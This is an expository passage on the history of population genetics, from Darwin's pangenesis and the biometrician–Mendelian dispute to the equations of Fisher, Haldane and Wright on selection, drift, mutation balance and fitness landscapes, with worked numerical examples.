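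Radick seems right about the review. Jenkin accepted selection on common variation, which was the kind Darwin cared about, and his case against sports rested partly on an arithmetic error. But choosing similar mates does not solve the problem of halving variance, as the calculation with r = 0.5 shows. Breeders' success over many generations was good evidence that variation persists, though Darwin still had no satisfactory explanation of why.

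Darwin offered a theory of heredity, *pangenesis*, in *The Variation of Animals and Plants Under Domestication* (1868). He proposed that every part of the body sheds minute particles called gemmules, which collect in the eggs and sperm (or pollen). Each gemmule either causes the part it came from to develop in the offspring or lies dormant for a generation or more. Since the body sheds gemmules throughout life, an animal could pass on changes it had acquired by using or neglecting an organ. Darwin did not invent pangenesis to answer Jenkin. Radick notes that Darwin had worked on the idea for decades, and that he liked it because it also explained healing, regeneration and the return of ancestral characters.

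Darwin even obtained a result much like Mendel's. He crossed ordinary snapdragons with a variety that had abnormally shaped flowers, and all the offspring looked ordinary. When these fertilised themselves, 88 of their seedlings had ordinary flowers, 37 had abnormal ones and two were intermediate. Mendel would have expected about three ordinary plants to each abnormal one. Darwin regarded the result as one pattern among many and did not derive a general law from it.

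In the 1880s the German zoologist August Weismann rejected the inheritance of acquired characters altogether. In many animals the cells that will produce eggs and sperm separate early from the rest of the body. Weismann argued that hereditary material passes only along this line of cells, and that a blacksmith's children therefore cannot inherit the strength he gains from his work. He also cut off the tails of mice for five generations, and all 901 of their young had normal tails. This was a weak test, because few followers of Lamarck expected animals to inherit injuries. Darwin had hoped that acquired characters would help replace the variation lost through blending, so Weismann's argument made the problem of variation worse for anyone who still believed in blending.

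### Biometricians and Mendelians

After the rediscovery of Mendel's work in 1900, two groups of biologists in Britain quarrelled over what it meant for evolution. The *biometricians*, led by Karl Pearson and W. F. R. Weldon, studied heredity by measuring large numbers of organisms, extending the work of Darwin's cousin Francis Galton. Galton had compared the heights of parents and children and was puzzled that the variation did not shrink from one generation to the next. Weldon measured a thousand female shore crabs from Naples and a thousand from Plymouth, and found that nearly all their dimensions varied smoothly around an average. He later reported that the crabs of Plymouth Sound were becoming narrower across the front of the shell while a breakwater trapped silt there. When he kept crabs in silty water, the survivors were narrower on average than those that died. This looked like selection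 acting on a small, continuous difference, as Darwin had described.

William Bateson led the *Mendelians* in Britain. They studied traits with sharply distinct forms, such as round and wrinkled peas, and thought, like de Vries, that new species arise in jumps. In 1902 Bateson wrote that the history of evolutionary thought would have been very different if Darwin had known Mendel's work. As Radick explains, Bateson meant that Darwin would have given up his theory of gradual change.

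Rao and Nanjundiah (2010) summarise the two positions in *J. B. S. Haldane, Ernst Mayr and the Beanbag Genetics Dispute*. The biometricians held that evolution proceeds by small steps and that selection determines its speed. The Mendelians held that differences in traits such as height were trivial, that important changes came from large mutations, and that the rate of mutation determined the speed of evolution. Each side thus tied its view of heredity to its view of what causes evolution. Continuous variation in a trait seemed to count against discrete hereditary factors, and discrete factors seemed to count against gradual selection.

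Selection experiments at first appeared to support the Mendelians. The Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen bred self-fertilising beans, and in 1903 he described nineteen *pure lines*, each descended from a single bean. Average bean weight ranged from about 0.35 grams in the lightest line to 0.64 in the heaviest. Selection within a line had no effect. In one line with an average of 0.45 grams, parent beans of 0.2 grams had offspring averaging 0.475 grams, and parents of 0.5 grams had offspring averaging 0.458. The differences within the line came from growing conditions, and the plants did not pass them on. Many biologists concluded that selection can only separate types that already exist.

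William Castle, an American geneticist, got a different result with hooded rats, which are white with a dark head and a dark stripe along the back. He selected one line for more dark fur and another for less. After more than a dozen generations, the first line was almost entirely dark on top and the second almost entirely white behind the head, and both had gone beyond the range of the original stock. Castle thought at first that selection had altered the gene for the hooded pattern itself. When he repeatedly crossed both lines with wild rats, their hooded descendants became more alike, and in 1919 he accepted that selection had accumulated other genes that modify the pattern.

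In a longer experiment, begun in Illinois in 1896, breeders selected maize for the oil content of its kernels. In every generation they bred from the top 20 per cent of plants in one line and the bottom 20 per cent in another. Charlesworth and Edwards report that the average of the high line eventually rose by more than twenty times the original plants' standard deviation (the square root of the variance). Selection can move a population far beyond its existing range if the population has many heritable differences to recombine, but each of Johannsen's pure lines had almost none.

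Fisher later used the pure lines as evidence against blending. If inheritance were blending, new mutations would have to restore the lost variation so quickly that a uniform line would regain almost all its heritable variation within ten generations. Selection would then have had an effect, but Johannsen found none.

### The Hardy–Weinberg result

In 1908 the English mathematician G. H. Hardy and the German physician Wilhelm Weinberg independently worked out what Mendel's rules imply for a whole population. Weinberg published about six months earlier, according to Rao and Nanjundiah, but his papers attracted little notice. Hill (2018), in *Contributions to quantitative genetic models by Yule and by Weinberg*, notes that geneticists spoke of "Hardy's law" until 1943.

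Consider a locus with two alleles, A and a, whose frequencies are p and q, so that p + q = 1. If organisms mate at random, producing an offspring is like drawing two alleles at random from the whole population. The chance of drawing A twice is p², the chance of drawing a twice is q², and the chance of drawing one of each is 2pq, because the A can come from either parent. The three genotypes AA, Aa and aa therefore occur in the proportions

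p² : 2pq : q².

A population of 1,000 with 400 AA, 400 Aa and 200 aa individuals contains 2,000 alleles at this locus. Of these, 800 + 400 = 1,200 are A, so p = 0.6 and q = 0.4. After one round of random mating, a new generation of 1,000 has on average 360 AA, 480 Aa and 160 aa. The number of A alleles is 720 + 480 = 1,200, as before. In later generations the genotype proportions also stay the same.

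| | AA | Aa | aa | Frequency of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 400 | 400 | 200 | 0.6 |
| Second generation | 360 | 480 | 160 | 0.6 |
| Third generation | 360 | 480 | 160 | 0.6 |

The result assumes no selection, mutation or migration, and a population large enough for chance to be negligible. Under these conditions, heredity alone does not reduce variation. A heterozygote may look intermediate between the two homozygotes, but it passes on either A or a unchanged.

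Chance removes variation from a finite population, but very slowly. Fisher calculated that it halves the variance in about 1.4n generations, where n is the number of breeding individuals. In a population of a million, this takes about 1.4 million generations, whereas blending inheritance would halve the variance in one. Mutation therefore has to supply far less new variation than Darwin had supposed, and useful alleles can remain in a population long enough for selection to accumulate them.

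Blending had seemed plausible because crosses between varieties often give intermediate offspring. Mendelian inheritance differs from blending in the next generation, when the original types should begin to reappear, but the difference is easy to miss if many genes are involved. Charlesworth and Edwards simulated a cross between two lines that differed at ten loci. The variance was 0.024 among 100 first-generation offspring and 0.034 among 100 second-generation offspring, a difference barely large enough to distinguish from chance. With ten loci, only about one second-generation plant in a million has exactly the same genotype as a given original parent.

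### Pearson's calculation and Yule's reply

The Hardy–Weinberg result concerns the alleles at one locus, so it does not explain why human height varies continuously or why relatives resemble one another as closely as they do. The statistician Udny Yule argued in 1902 that Mendel's laws and the biometricians' measurements might be compatible, because many Mendelian factors could affect the same trait. Ten loci of equal effect with no dominance, for example, would give 21 possible heights, which small differences in nutrition would blur into a continuous range.

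Pearson tested this idea mathematically in 1904. He assumed many loci of equal importance, with complete dominance and both alleles equally common at each locus. His model gave a *correlation* of 1/3 between parents and children, where 0 means that a parent's height does not help to predict the child's and 1 means that it predicts the child's height perfectly. Hill reports that the measured values for human traits were about 0.45 to 0.5. Pearson concluded that Mendelian inheritance could not account for such traits.

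Yule replied in 1906 that the discrepancy came from assuming complete dominance. If heterozygotes are exactly halfway between the two homozygotes, the correlation is 1/2. Partial dominance or environmental differences would reduce it somewhat, so the observed values are consistent with this account. Pearson did not change his mind. Weinberg published a more general treatment in 1910 that took the environment into account, but it had almost no influence.

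### Fisher's 1918 paper

Fisher (1918), in *The Correlation between Relatives on the Supposition of Mendelian Inheritance*, introduced the term "variance". He preferred it to the standard deviation because the variances due to independent causes add up. If one cause alone would give a standard deviation of 3 cm and another 4 cm, the two together give 5 cm, since 9 + 16 = 25. The first cause therefore accounts for 9/25, or 36 per cent, of the variance. Standard deviations cannot be divided into shares this way, because 3 and 4 do not add up to 5.

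Fisher then considered brothers, whose heights had a correlation of about 0.54. This meant that 46 per cent of the variance lay between sons of the same parents. Since brothers have identical ancestors, ancestry could not account for this part. He did not think the environment could either, because earlier studies had found that it had little effect on height, and identical twins differed much less than ordinary brothers. Mendelian inheritance can explain the variation, because a parent who is heterozygous at many loci passes a different random selection of alleles to each child.

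Fisher dropped Pearson's assumptions, allowing loci to differ in importance, alleles to have any frequencies, and heterozygotes to have any height. He showed that as the number of loci grows, the distribution of heights approaches the normal curve that the biometricians had found. To work out the correlations between relatives, he had to divide the variance due to each locus into two parts.

Suppose that a locus has two equally common alleles, T and t, and that T is dominant. People with at least one T average 170 cm and people with none average 166 cm. The mean height is 169 cm, and the variance is ¼ × 3² + ¾ × 1² = 3. Now find the straight line that best predicts height from the number of copies of T:

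| Genotype | Share of population | Height (cm) | Prediction from the line (cm) | Remainder (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tt | ¼ | 166 | 167 | −1 |
| Tt | ½ | 170 | 169 | +1 |
| TT | ¼ | 170 | 171 | −1 |

The variance of the predictions is ¼ × 2² + ½ × 0² + ¼ × 2² = 2. This is the *additive genetic variance*, V_A, the part that comes from adding up the average effects of the alleles. The variance of the remainders, 1, is the *dominance variance*, V_D. It arises because the effect of one T depends on whether the other allele is also T. The two variances sum to the total of 3.

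For any allele frequencies under random mating, the formulas that Charlesworth and Edwards give amount to

V_A = 2pq[a + d(q − p)]² and V_D = (2pqd)²,

where p is the frequency of the allele that increases height, a is half the difference between the two homozygotes, and d is the distance of the heterozygote above their midpoint. In the example both a and d are 2 cm. The additive variance depends on the population as well as on the gene. If T rose to a frequency of 90 per cent, it would have the same effect on each person's height, but V_A would fall from 2 to about 0.03 and would be only 18 per cent of the genetic variance. Almost everyone would then have at least one T, so an extra copy would seldom make a difference.

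Parents and children resemble each other only through the additive part, because a parent passes on only one allele from each pair. Their expected correlation is ½V_A/V_T, where V_T is the total variance of the trait, including any environmental part. In the example this is ½ × 2/3 = 1/3, Pearson's figure. If heterozygotes were 168 cm tall instead, V_A would still be 2 but V_D would be zero, and the correlation would be ½, as Yule found.

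At any locus, two siblings have a one in four chance of inheriting the same pair of alleles from their parents, so their expected correlation is (½V_A + ¼V_D)/V_T, or about 0.42 in the example. These formulas hold for any number of loci if one adds up the variances and ignores *epistasis*, the interaction between loci. They allowed biologists to estimate V_A from measurements of relatives without identifying any genes. For instance, if the correlation between parent and child were 0.45, V_A would be 90 per cent of the variance in height. Fisher also allowed for the tendency of tall people to marry each other, which raises all the correlations.

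The pattern agreed well with Pearson's measurements, in which siblings were slightly more alike than parents and children. Yule had thought it impossible to use correlations to tell the effects of dominance from those of the environment. Fisher answered that siblings make it possible, because dominance lowers their correlation only half as much as it lowers the correlation between parent and child. On this basis he attributed a considerable part of the variance to dominance, probably wrongly. According to Charlesworth and Edwards, later research found that the extra resemblance between siblings comes mainly from their shared environment, a complication that Weinberg had raised in 1910. The same research confirmed Fisher's main assumption that many genes of small effect influence height.

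Fisher's paper showed that the biometricians and the Mendelians could both be right about heredity, because traits can vary continuously even though the factors behind them are discrete. Mendel had suggested this, and by 1910 Herman Nilsson-Ehle in Sweden and Edward East in the United States had tested the idea in plants. But a verbal explanation that many factors together could produce continuous variation did not answer Pearson's objection that they would produce the wrong correlations. Pearson had a formal model whose conclusion followed from its assumptions, but he mistook a result about complete dominance for a result about Mendelian inheritance in general.

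The two camps still disagreed about whether mutation or selection determines the direction and speed of evolution, and a theory of resemblance between relatives could not settle this. Fisher took up the question in 1930 using evidence from fruit flies, in which a given mutation seldom occurs in more than one individual in 100,000. At that rate, mutation alone would take about 100,000 generations to change a population much at one locus, and even a very slight survival disadvantage would stop the change early.

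## What the equations of Fisher, Haldane and Wright showed, 1922–1932

To decide whether mutation or selection directs evolution, biologists had to know how fast each can change a population with Mendelian inheritance. Provine's *The Origins of Theoretical Population Genetics* (2001) traces much of the work of Fisher, Haldane and Wright to the controversy over gradual change and the power of selection. Fisher published a first account in 1922 and a book in 1930. Haldane began a series of papers in 1924, and Wright published a long paper in 1931. As in the two-type model, all three calculated each generation's frequencies from those of the previous one, but they tracked alleles in organisms that mate.

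### Selection on a recessive allele

Suppose that an allele a harms only organisms with two copies of it, and that a fraction k of these die before breeding while all the others survive. If q is the frequency of a and mating is random, aa organisms make up q² of the newborns. Their deaths remove kq² of the population, and every allele they carried at this locus was an a. The frequency of a in the next generation is therefore

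q' = (q − kq²) / (1 − kq²).

Haldane published this relation in a slightly different form in 1924, and H. T. J. Norton, a Cambridge mathematician, had found an equivalent one in 1910. If one aa organism in ten dies (k = 0.1), the equation gives these results:

| Frequency of a | Newborns that are aa | Frequency one generation later | Fall, as a share of the starting frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.4872 | 2.6% |
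| 0.1 | 1% | 0.0991 | 0.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 0.00999 | 0.1% |

A rare recessive allele barely responds to selection because nearly all its copies are in heterozygotes. When its frequency is 0.01, 1 of every 10,000 newborns is aa and 198 are Aa, so selection can act on only 2 of the 200 copies.

Even killing every aa organism removes the recessive allele slowly. With k = 1 the equation reduces to q' = q/(1 + q), so 1/q grows by exactly 1 in each generation. A breeder whose stock is one-quarter recessive (q = ½) needs about a thousand generations to reduce the recessives to one in a million. Haldane therefore found it unsurprising that recessive sports still appear in most domestic breeds. In 1917 the geneticist R. C. Punnett had used a similar calculation, supplied by Hardy, to argue against eugenics. Charlesworth (2022), in *Fisher's historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio*, reports Fisher's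 reply, which disputed only Punnett's assumption that a trait such as mental disability must depend on a single recessive gene.

A useful recessive spreads just as slowly at first. With an advantage of one in a thousand, Haldane's formula implies that a dominant character takes about 9,200 generations to go from one organism in a million to one in a hundred, while a recessive character takes about 995,000. Anyone who understood Mendel could have worked out without equations that heterozygotes hide recessive alleles from selection, but would hardly have guessed that this makes a hundredfold difference.

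In 1964 Haldane listed six assumptions behind the equation:

- The population is infinite, so chance plays no part.
- Generations do not overlap.
- Mating is random.
- The locus has two alleles, and one is completely recessive in its effect on fitness.
- Heterozygotes pass on their two alleles equally often, and there is no mutation.
- Selection has the same strength in every generation and in both sexes.

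Hardly any population meets all six conditions, but some conditions matter much more than others. In a later paper of his series, Haldane found that overlapping generations make little difference when selection is slow. Complete recessiveness, however, matters a great deal. If aa organisms lose 10 per cent of their fitness and heterozygotes lose 1 per cent, an allele at a frequency of 0.01 declines about eleven times as fast as the table shows.

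### The peppered moth

Haldane applied his mathematics to the peppered moth, a pale, speckled insect that rests on bark by day. Naturalists first recorded a dark form in Manchester in 1848, and by the end of the century it had almost replaced the pale form there. Darkness is dominant, so the pale moths are the recessives. Haldane assumed that dark moths rose from 1 per cent of the population in 1848 to 99 per cent in 1898. The moth usually has one brood a year, which makes fifty generations. For slow selection he had derived the approximation

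kn = u_n − u_0 + ln(u_n / u_0),

where n is the number of generations and u is the ratio of dominant to recessive alleles. Here u rises from about 0.005 to 9, so kn is about 16.5 and k about 0.33. Two pale moths survived for every three dark ones, which gives the dark form an advantage of about 50 per cent.

Some naturalists thought that pollution had changed the moths directly. Haldane calculated that this would have required one pale moth in five to mutate in each generation. At that rate, breeders could not have obtained pale stocks that bred true, but they had.

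According to Haldane, few if any biologists accepted his figure, because they were used to thinking of advantages of 1 per cent or less. Opinion changed in the 1950s, when Bernard Kettlewell of Oxford released moths in woodland and found that birds ate more of the conspicuous form. Haldane judged from these experiments that dark moths had at least twice the fitness of pale ones in one soot-blackened wood. But fitness depends on more than deaths from predators. Cook and Turner (2020), in *Fifty per cent and all that*, cite a 1956 letter in which Haldane asked Kettlewell how many extra pale moths died each day and what fraction of their eggs moths lay at each age. The second question mattered because a bird that eats a female after she has laid all her eggs does not reduce her fitness.

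Haldane's figure of 50 per cent is also uncertain. If dark moths had reached 95 per cent of the population by 1898 instead of 99, the same formula would give an advantage of 25 per cent. Cook and Turner consider 15 to 30 per cent more plausible than 50. When the air became cleaner, dark moths declined, falling at one site on the Wirral, near Liverpool, from 94.2 per cent of the population in 1959 to 2.7 per cent in 2002. Records from industrial areas suggest that dark moths had a disadvantage of 20 to 30 per cent during this decline.

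Some critics later accused Kettlewell of fraud. Cook and Turner answer that several separate experiments support the role of birds, so a flaw in any one of them matters little. One of these was the geneticist Michael Majerus's last experiment, designed to meet criticisms of the earlier work and published by colleagues in 2012, after his death. In 2016 Van't Hof and colleagues identified the mutation behind the dark form as a transposable element, a piece of DNA that can move from one place in the genome to another. They estimated an advantage of up to about 20 per cent. Haldane, who used only dates, rough frequencies and the fact that the dark form was genetically dominant, was therefore right that selection had been far stronger than biologists believed, although he probably overestimated it.

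### Competition and the strength of selection

Haldane showed in a 1930 paper that intense competition does not always produce intense selection, although many biologists assumed it did. He imagined two types of organism with normally distributed viability and slightly different averages, and supposed that every individual below some threshold dies. When half the population dies, the strength of selection, k, is about 0.8 times the difference between the averages, measured in standard deviations. When 999 in every 1,000 die, k is about 3.4 times that difference, so selection is only about four times as strong even though the number of survivors has fallen by a factor of five hundred.

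The direction of selection can even reverse if one type is more variable as well as fitter on average. When few individuals die, most of them come from the bottom of the distribution, where the more variable type is overrepresented. If one type's mean and standard deviation both exceed the other's by the same small amount, it loses ground when mortality is below 15.9 per cent and gains ground when mortality is higher. Haldane noted that infant mortality in most industrial countries had fallen from well above this level to well below it within fifty years, and thought that selection on some human genes had probably changed direction as a result.

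The effect of selection also depends on which individuals compete with each other. Haldane's 1924 paper describes three litters of twenty embryos, one all strong, one all weak and one half of each. Each mother has room for only ten young. Suppose three strong embryos survive for every two weak ones when equal numbers compete. Selection can act only in the mixed litter, so 16 strong and 14 weak embryos survive in total. If all sixty had competed with one another, 18 strong and 12 weak would have survived.

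### Mutation against selection

Haldane (1932), in *The Causes of Evolution*, argued that neither mutation nor the inheritance of acquired characters can prevail against natural selection of even moderate strength, and he asked critics to accept the argument unless they could find a fallacy in it. The argument depends on comparing rates. Suppose that mutation converts a fraction μ of the normal alleles into a harmful one in each generation. If heterozygotes have a disadvantage s, selection removes about a fraction s of the harmful copies. Gains and losses balance when μ = sq, so the allele settles at a frequency of

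q = μ/s.

If the allele is completely recessive, selection removes kq² instead, and the balance is at

q = √(μ/k).

With a mutation rate of one in 100,000 and a disadvantage of 1 per cent, the first formula gives a frequency of 0.1 per cent and the second about 3.2 per cent. The mutant gene stays rare in both cases. Mutation can make it common only if μ is about as large as the disadvantage or larger, and mutation rates are generally very low.

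The second formula implies that, at the balance, the proportion of newborns that die of a recessive disease, kq², equals μ however severe the disease is. If doctors reduced k from 1 to 0.1, the disease would eventually become ten times as common and kill as many people as before.

Haldane also used the balance to make the first estimate of a human mutation rate. Diseases such as haemophilia and some muscular dystrophies come from recessive alleles on the X chromosome. Males have one X chromosome and females have two, so males carry a third of all copies of a gene on it, and a single harmful copy gives a male the disease. Suppose one boy in 10,000 has such a disease and none of these boys has children. Each generation then loses a third of the harmful copies, or one in 30,000 of all copies of the gene. If the disease stays equally common, mutation must produce new harmful copies at the same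 rate.

This reasoning assumes that the population has reached the balance. Haldane showed in 1939 and 1940 that harmful dominants and X-linked recessives reach it fairly quickly. Other recessives may take several thousand generations to get halfway, so estimates that assume they have reached it can be badly wrong.

In 1927 Haldane reached a more surprising result for a recessive type with an advantage of 0.8 per cent. He supposed that its allele mutates to the dominant one at a rate of 4 in 10,000, and that the reverse mutation occurs at a rate of one in a million. If the recessive allele starts out rare, the population settles with about seven recessives per million. If it starts above a frequency of about one in twenty, recessives become almost 90 per cent of the population. Two populations under identical conditions can therefore remain in opposite states because they started with different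 allele frequencies. Haldane thought such cases would be rare.

### Heterozygote advantage

Biologists had usually thought of selection as a process in which a fitter form replaces a less fit one, and so uses up variation. Fisher showed in 1922 that selection can also preserve variation. Let the fitnesses of AA, Aa and aa be 1 − s, 1 and 1 − t. If A has frequency p and a has frequency q, an A allele is paired with another A with probability p, so its average fitness is 1 − sp. Likewise the average fitness of an a allele is 1 − tq. Neither allele gains on the other when sp = tq, which happens at

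q = s/(s + t).

If AA organisms have a 10 per cent disadvantage relative to Aa, and aa organisms an 80 per cent one, a stays at a frequency of 11 per cent even though two copies are nearly lethal. This balance is stable because, if a becomes rarer, a smaller share of its copies are in aa organisms, so its average fitness rises and it becomes more common again. If heterozygotes are instead less fit than both homozygotes, the balance is unstable and one allele disappears.

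Fisher could have given this argument in words, and he stated that the balance was stable without formally proving it. Charlesworth notes that geneticists already knew heterozygote advantage could explain why inbreeding reduces fitness, but nobody had worked out its effect on a population. The first convincing case at a single locus came only in 1954, when Anthony Allison studied the allele for sickle-cell haemoglobin. Two copies of the allele cause severe anaemia, while one copy gives some protection against malaria.

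Haldane suspected something similar in the peppered moth, because pale moths had never quite vanished from Manchester. The later decline of the dark form allowed a test. Cook and Turner estimate that the share of dark moths on the Wirral that were heterozygous rose from about 40 to 98 per cent as the dark form became rare. If heterozygotes had been fitter than dark homozygotes, the apparent advantage of pale moths should have shrunk, but it tended to grow. Pale moths had probably been arriving from outside the city, since young caterpillars can drift on the wind on silk threads.

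### The survival of a new mutation

An advantageous mutation begins as a single copy, and its first carrier may leave no surviving offspring through bad luck. Fisher analysed this in 1922 by assuming that the number of surviving offspring follows a Poisson distribution, the pattern that arises when many independent events each have a small probability. If carriers leave 1.1 surviving offspring on average, an advantage of 10 per cent, the mutation still has a chance of e^−1.1, or 33 per cent, of disappearing in the first generation.

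Haldane worked out the eventual outcome in 1927. Let x be the probability that a mutation with advantage k finally dies out. Each of the carrier's offspring starts a separate line that also dies out with probability x, and adding up the possibilities gives

x = e^((1 + k)(x − 1)).

A mutation with a small advantage k has a probability of survival of about 2k. One with a 1 per cent advantage is lost about 98 times in 100, and one with a 10 per cent advantage about 82 times in 100. But mutations recur, and a mutation with a 1 per cent advantage is more likely than not to become established if it arises 35 separate times.

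Jenkin was therefore right that most useful sports disappear, but wrong about what happens to the rest. In his example, an animal had double the usual chance of surviving. Once such an animal is adult, Haldane's equation gives its mutation an 80 per cent chance of lasting if the mutation is dominant and does not blend away. In a large population, this chance does not depend on the population's size. A recessive mutation in a large, randomly mating population gains almost nothing from selection until luck has made it fairly common, and Haldane thought a single recessive mutation had a negligible chance of becoming established.

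These results agree with Darwin, who had written only that individuals with an advantage have the best chance of surviving, but not with the common summary that advantageous variations spread. They also imply, as Charlesworth points out, that populations facing the same conditions may adapt through different mutations, because chance decides which ones survive. Human populations, for example, have evolved resistance to malaria through several different genetic changes.

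### Random drift

Chance continues to affect an allele after it has become common. In 1921 the Dutch biologists Arend and Anna Hagedoorn argued that chance differences in which individuals breed reduce variation more than selection does. Fisher thought the question important, but wrote that the Hagedoorns lacked the statistical knowledge to deal with it.

A population of N organisms has 2N copies of each gene. Pick two copies at random from the next generation. The chance that both descend from the same parental copy is 1/(2N), and in that case they are identical. Otherwise they are as likely to differ as two copies from the previous generation. If H is the *heterozygosity*, the probability that two randomly chosen copies differ, then without selection or mutation

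H' = (1 − 1/(2N))·H.

| Breeding population | Loss of heterozygosity per generation | Generations to lose half |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 14 |
| 100 | 0.5% | 138 |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 14,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00005% | 1.4 million |

Fisher's 1922 paper gave the rate as 1/(4N). He had converted allele frequencies to a different scale to simplify the algebra, and wrongly assumed that the average change due to chance was still zero on that scale. Wright reached 1/(2N) by another method in a 1925 manuscript and could not at first see why the two answers disagreed. After they corresponded, Fisher found his mistake and published a correction in 1930. Wright published his own account in 1931. Errors in formal theories can go unnoticed for years, but Fisher and Wright had started from the same assumptions and got different numbers, so they knew one of them had made a mistake.

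The factor of two hardly affected Fisher's reply to the Hagedoorns, because he believed that most species have at least tens of thousands of breeding members and often millions. More importantly, selection largely determines the fate of a common allele if 4Nk is much greater than 1, and chance does if it is much less. With an advantage (k) of one in a thousand, 4Nk is 0.4 in a population (N) of 100 and 4,000 in a population of a million. The same advantage can therefore decide an allele's fate in a large population but hardly matter in a small one. Fisher and the Hagedoorns could not have settled their disagreement by verbal argument, because either could be right depending on N.

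### Large and small mutations

In his 1930 book, Fisher also argued geometrically that adaptation proceeds by small steps. Discover's *The genetics of adaptation, mutations of large effect?* illustrates the argument with a microscope that is slightly out of focus. A tiny turn of the knob has about an even chance of sharpening the image, while a large turn will probably overshoot. Large mutations are also likely to alter several traits at once, and some of those changes will do harm.

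To make this exact, describe an organism by n traits, so that it corresponds to a point in n-dimensional space, and let z be its distance from the best possible combination of traits. A mutation moves the point a distance r in a random direction. The mutation is an improvement only if the new point lies inside a sphere of radius z around the optimum. When r is tiny the surface of the sphere is almost flat at that scale, and about half of all directions lead inside. When n is large, the probability of an improvement is approximately

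1 − Φ(r√n / 2z),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x. As the number of traits grows, a mutation of a given size becomes less likely to help.

In 1983 the geneticist Motoo Kimura pointed out that Fisher had left out the survival of new mutations. A very small improvement gives a very small advantage, and by Haldane's result chance will nearly always eliminate it. If the advantage is proportional to r, one should multiply the probability of an improvement by r. For an organism with 100 traits this gives:

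| Size of mutation (r/z) | Probability that it is an improvement | Relative chance that it occurs as an improvement and survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 46% | 1.0 |
| 0.10 | 31% | 3.4 |
| 0.15 | 23% | 3.7 |
| 0.20 | 16% | 3.4 |
| 0.40 | 2% | 1.0 |
| 0.60 | 0.1% | 0.1 |

If mutations of all these sizes are equally common, those of intermediate size contribute most to adaptation. Fisher was right that small mutations are the most likely to be improvements, but wrong to infer that the smallest ones contribute most to evolution. His own book contained a derivation of the survival probability, so he had both parts of the calculation but did not combine them. The microscope analogy explains his half of the argument without mathematics, but Kimura's half involves two opposing tendencies, and finding the balance between them requires calculation.

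### Three pictures of evolution

Once Fisher had corrected his error, he, Haldane and Wright largely agreed on the algebra but still pictured evolution differently. The historian Joe Cain describes their research agendas as significantly different. Fisher thought that evolution happens mainly in large populations, where selection acts on many genes of small effect and drift hardly matters. In *Mathematical Darwinism*, a review of Fisher's 1930 book, Haldane placed the book among works that are often inaccurate in detail but lay the foundations of new branches of science.

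Wright believed that selection in one large population is too slow to explain how quickly and variously organisms have adapted. As *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem* (2011) explains, he proposed that species evolve fastest when divided into small, partly isolated groups, in which chance and selection work together. He called this the *shifting balance* and illustrated it with the image of an adaptive landscape. The theory's importance depends on epistasis, the interaction between genes. Haldane described fruit flies in which either of two recessive mutations shortened life but the two together lengthened it. Selection in a large population would remove each mutation before the useful combination could become common. In a small group, chance might make both common enough for selection to favour the pair, and migrants could then carry them to other groups. Fisher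 had analysed gene interaction in 1918, but he gave it a much smaller part in evolution than Wright did.

Haldane worked through separate cases rather than committing himself to one general picture. These included strong selection on single genes and adaptation in places that receive migrants. In a 1930 paper he considered animals colonising a cave while others of the original type keep arriving from outside. If each generation's migrants equal 1 per cent of the cave population, a dominant allele suited to the cave persists as long as its advantage exceeds 1 per cent. A recessive allele needs an advantage of more than 4 per cent, and even then it disappears if it starts out too rare. A naturalist could have recognised without mathematics that migration hinders local adaptation, but would have had no reason to expect a recessive allele to need four times the advantage of a dominant one.

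Haldane later remarked that each of the three looked for data that suited his own methods, Wright in small isolated populations, Fisher in somewhat larger ones and Haldane himself in larger ones still. Wright and Fisher quarrelled over Wright's shifting balance theory for the rest of their lives, sometimes bitterly, and according to Genes to Genomes the debate continued after Wright died in 1988. They had agreed since 1930 that heterozygosity falls by a fraction 1/(2N) per generation, where N is the population size, but they never settled how large N usually is in nature.

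## Whether natural selection maximises anything

Darwin wrote that natural selection works "at the improvement of each organic being", and many biologists still reason this way. Birch (2015), in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, quotes textbooks on ecology and animal behaviour that assume selection maximises fitness. He reports that most population geneticists doubt that anyone can justify this assumption. Part of the trouble is that "maximise" is ambiguous. It can apply to the average fitness of a population or to the behaviour of one organism, and it can mean that fitness reaches a peak or only that it keeps rising. Fisher and Wright both began with the average fitness of a population.

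### Fisher's theorem and its usual reading

In his 1930 book, Fisher presented a "fundamental theorem of natural selection". According to the theorem, a population's fitness increases at a rate equal to its genetic variance in fitness, by which he meant the additive variance of his 1918 paper. He compared the theorem to the second law of thermodynamics.

The reasoning is easy to follow for asexual organisms with constant fitnesses. Each type's share of the population is multiplied by w/w̄, so the new mean fitness is the average of w² divided by w̄. The change in the mean is therefore

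Δw̄ = (average of w² − w̄²) / w̄ = Var(w) / w̄.

In the two-type example from the first section, the variance in fitness is initially 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.0009, so mean fitness (w̄) rises by 0.0009/1.01, from 1.01 to about 1.0109. Fisher treated time as continuous, which removes the division by w̄.

Because a variance cannot be negative, most geneticists, including Wright, took Fisher to be claiming that selection always raises mean fitness, or at least never lowers it, in sexual populations as well. Fisher protested in 1941 that he had never written about how mean fitness evolves, but this reading persisted for another thirty years.

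### Wright's landscape

In 1932 Wright pictured evolution as movement over a landscape. Each point stands for a possible genetic make-up of the population, and its height is the mean fitness of a population with that make-up. Selection moves the population uphill until it reaches a peak. *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem* notes that Wright often used Fisher's theorem to describe this climb.

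With one locus and two alleles, the map shrinks to a line on which q, the frequency of allele a, runs from 0 to 1. If mating is random and each genotype has a constant fitness, then

Δq = [q(1 − q) / 2w̄] × dw̄/dq.

The last factor, the slope of the landscape, is twice the difference in average fitness between copies of a and copies of A, so allele a becomes more common exactly when the landscape rises toward higher frequencies of a. The factor q(1 − q) makes allele frequencies change slowly when either allele is rare, however steep the slope.

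In the earlier example of heterozygote advantage, AA, Aa and aa organisms have fitnesses of 0.9, 1 and 0.2. At q = 0.05, mean fitness is 0.908 and its slope with respect to q is 0.11, so q rises by about 0.003 in one generation. At q = 0.2 the slope is −0.16 and q falls. The slope is zero at the stable equilibrium, q = 1/9, where mean fitness peaks at 0.911. Mean fitness cannot reach 1 because random mating cannot produce a population made up entirely of heterozygotes.

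Birch lists the conditions under which mathematicians have proved that mean fitness rises until the population stops at a peak. The conditions are that one locus controls fitness, mating is random, genotypes differ only in survival, and a genotype's fitness does not depend on how common it is.

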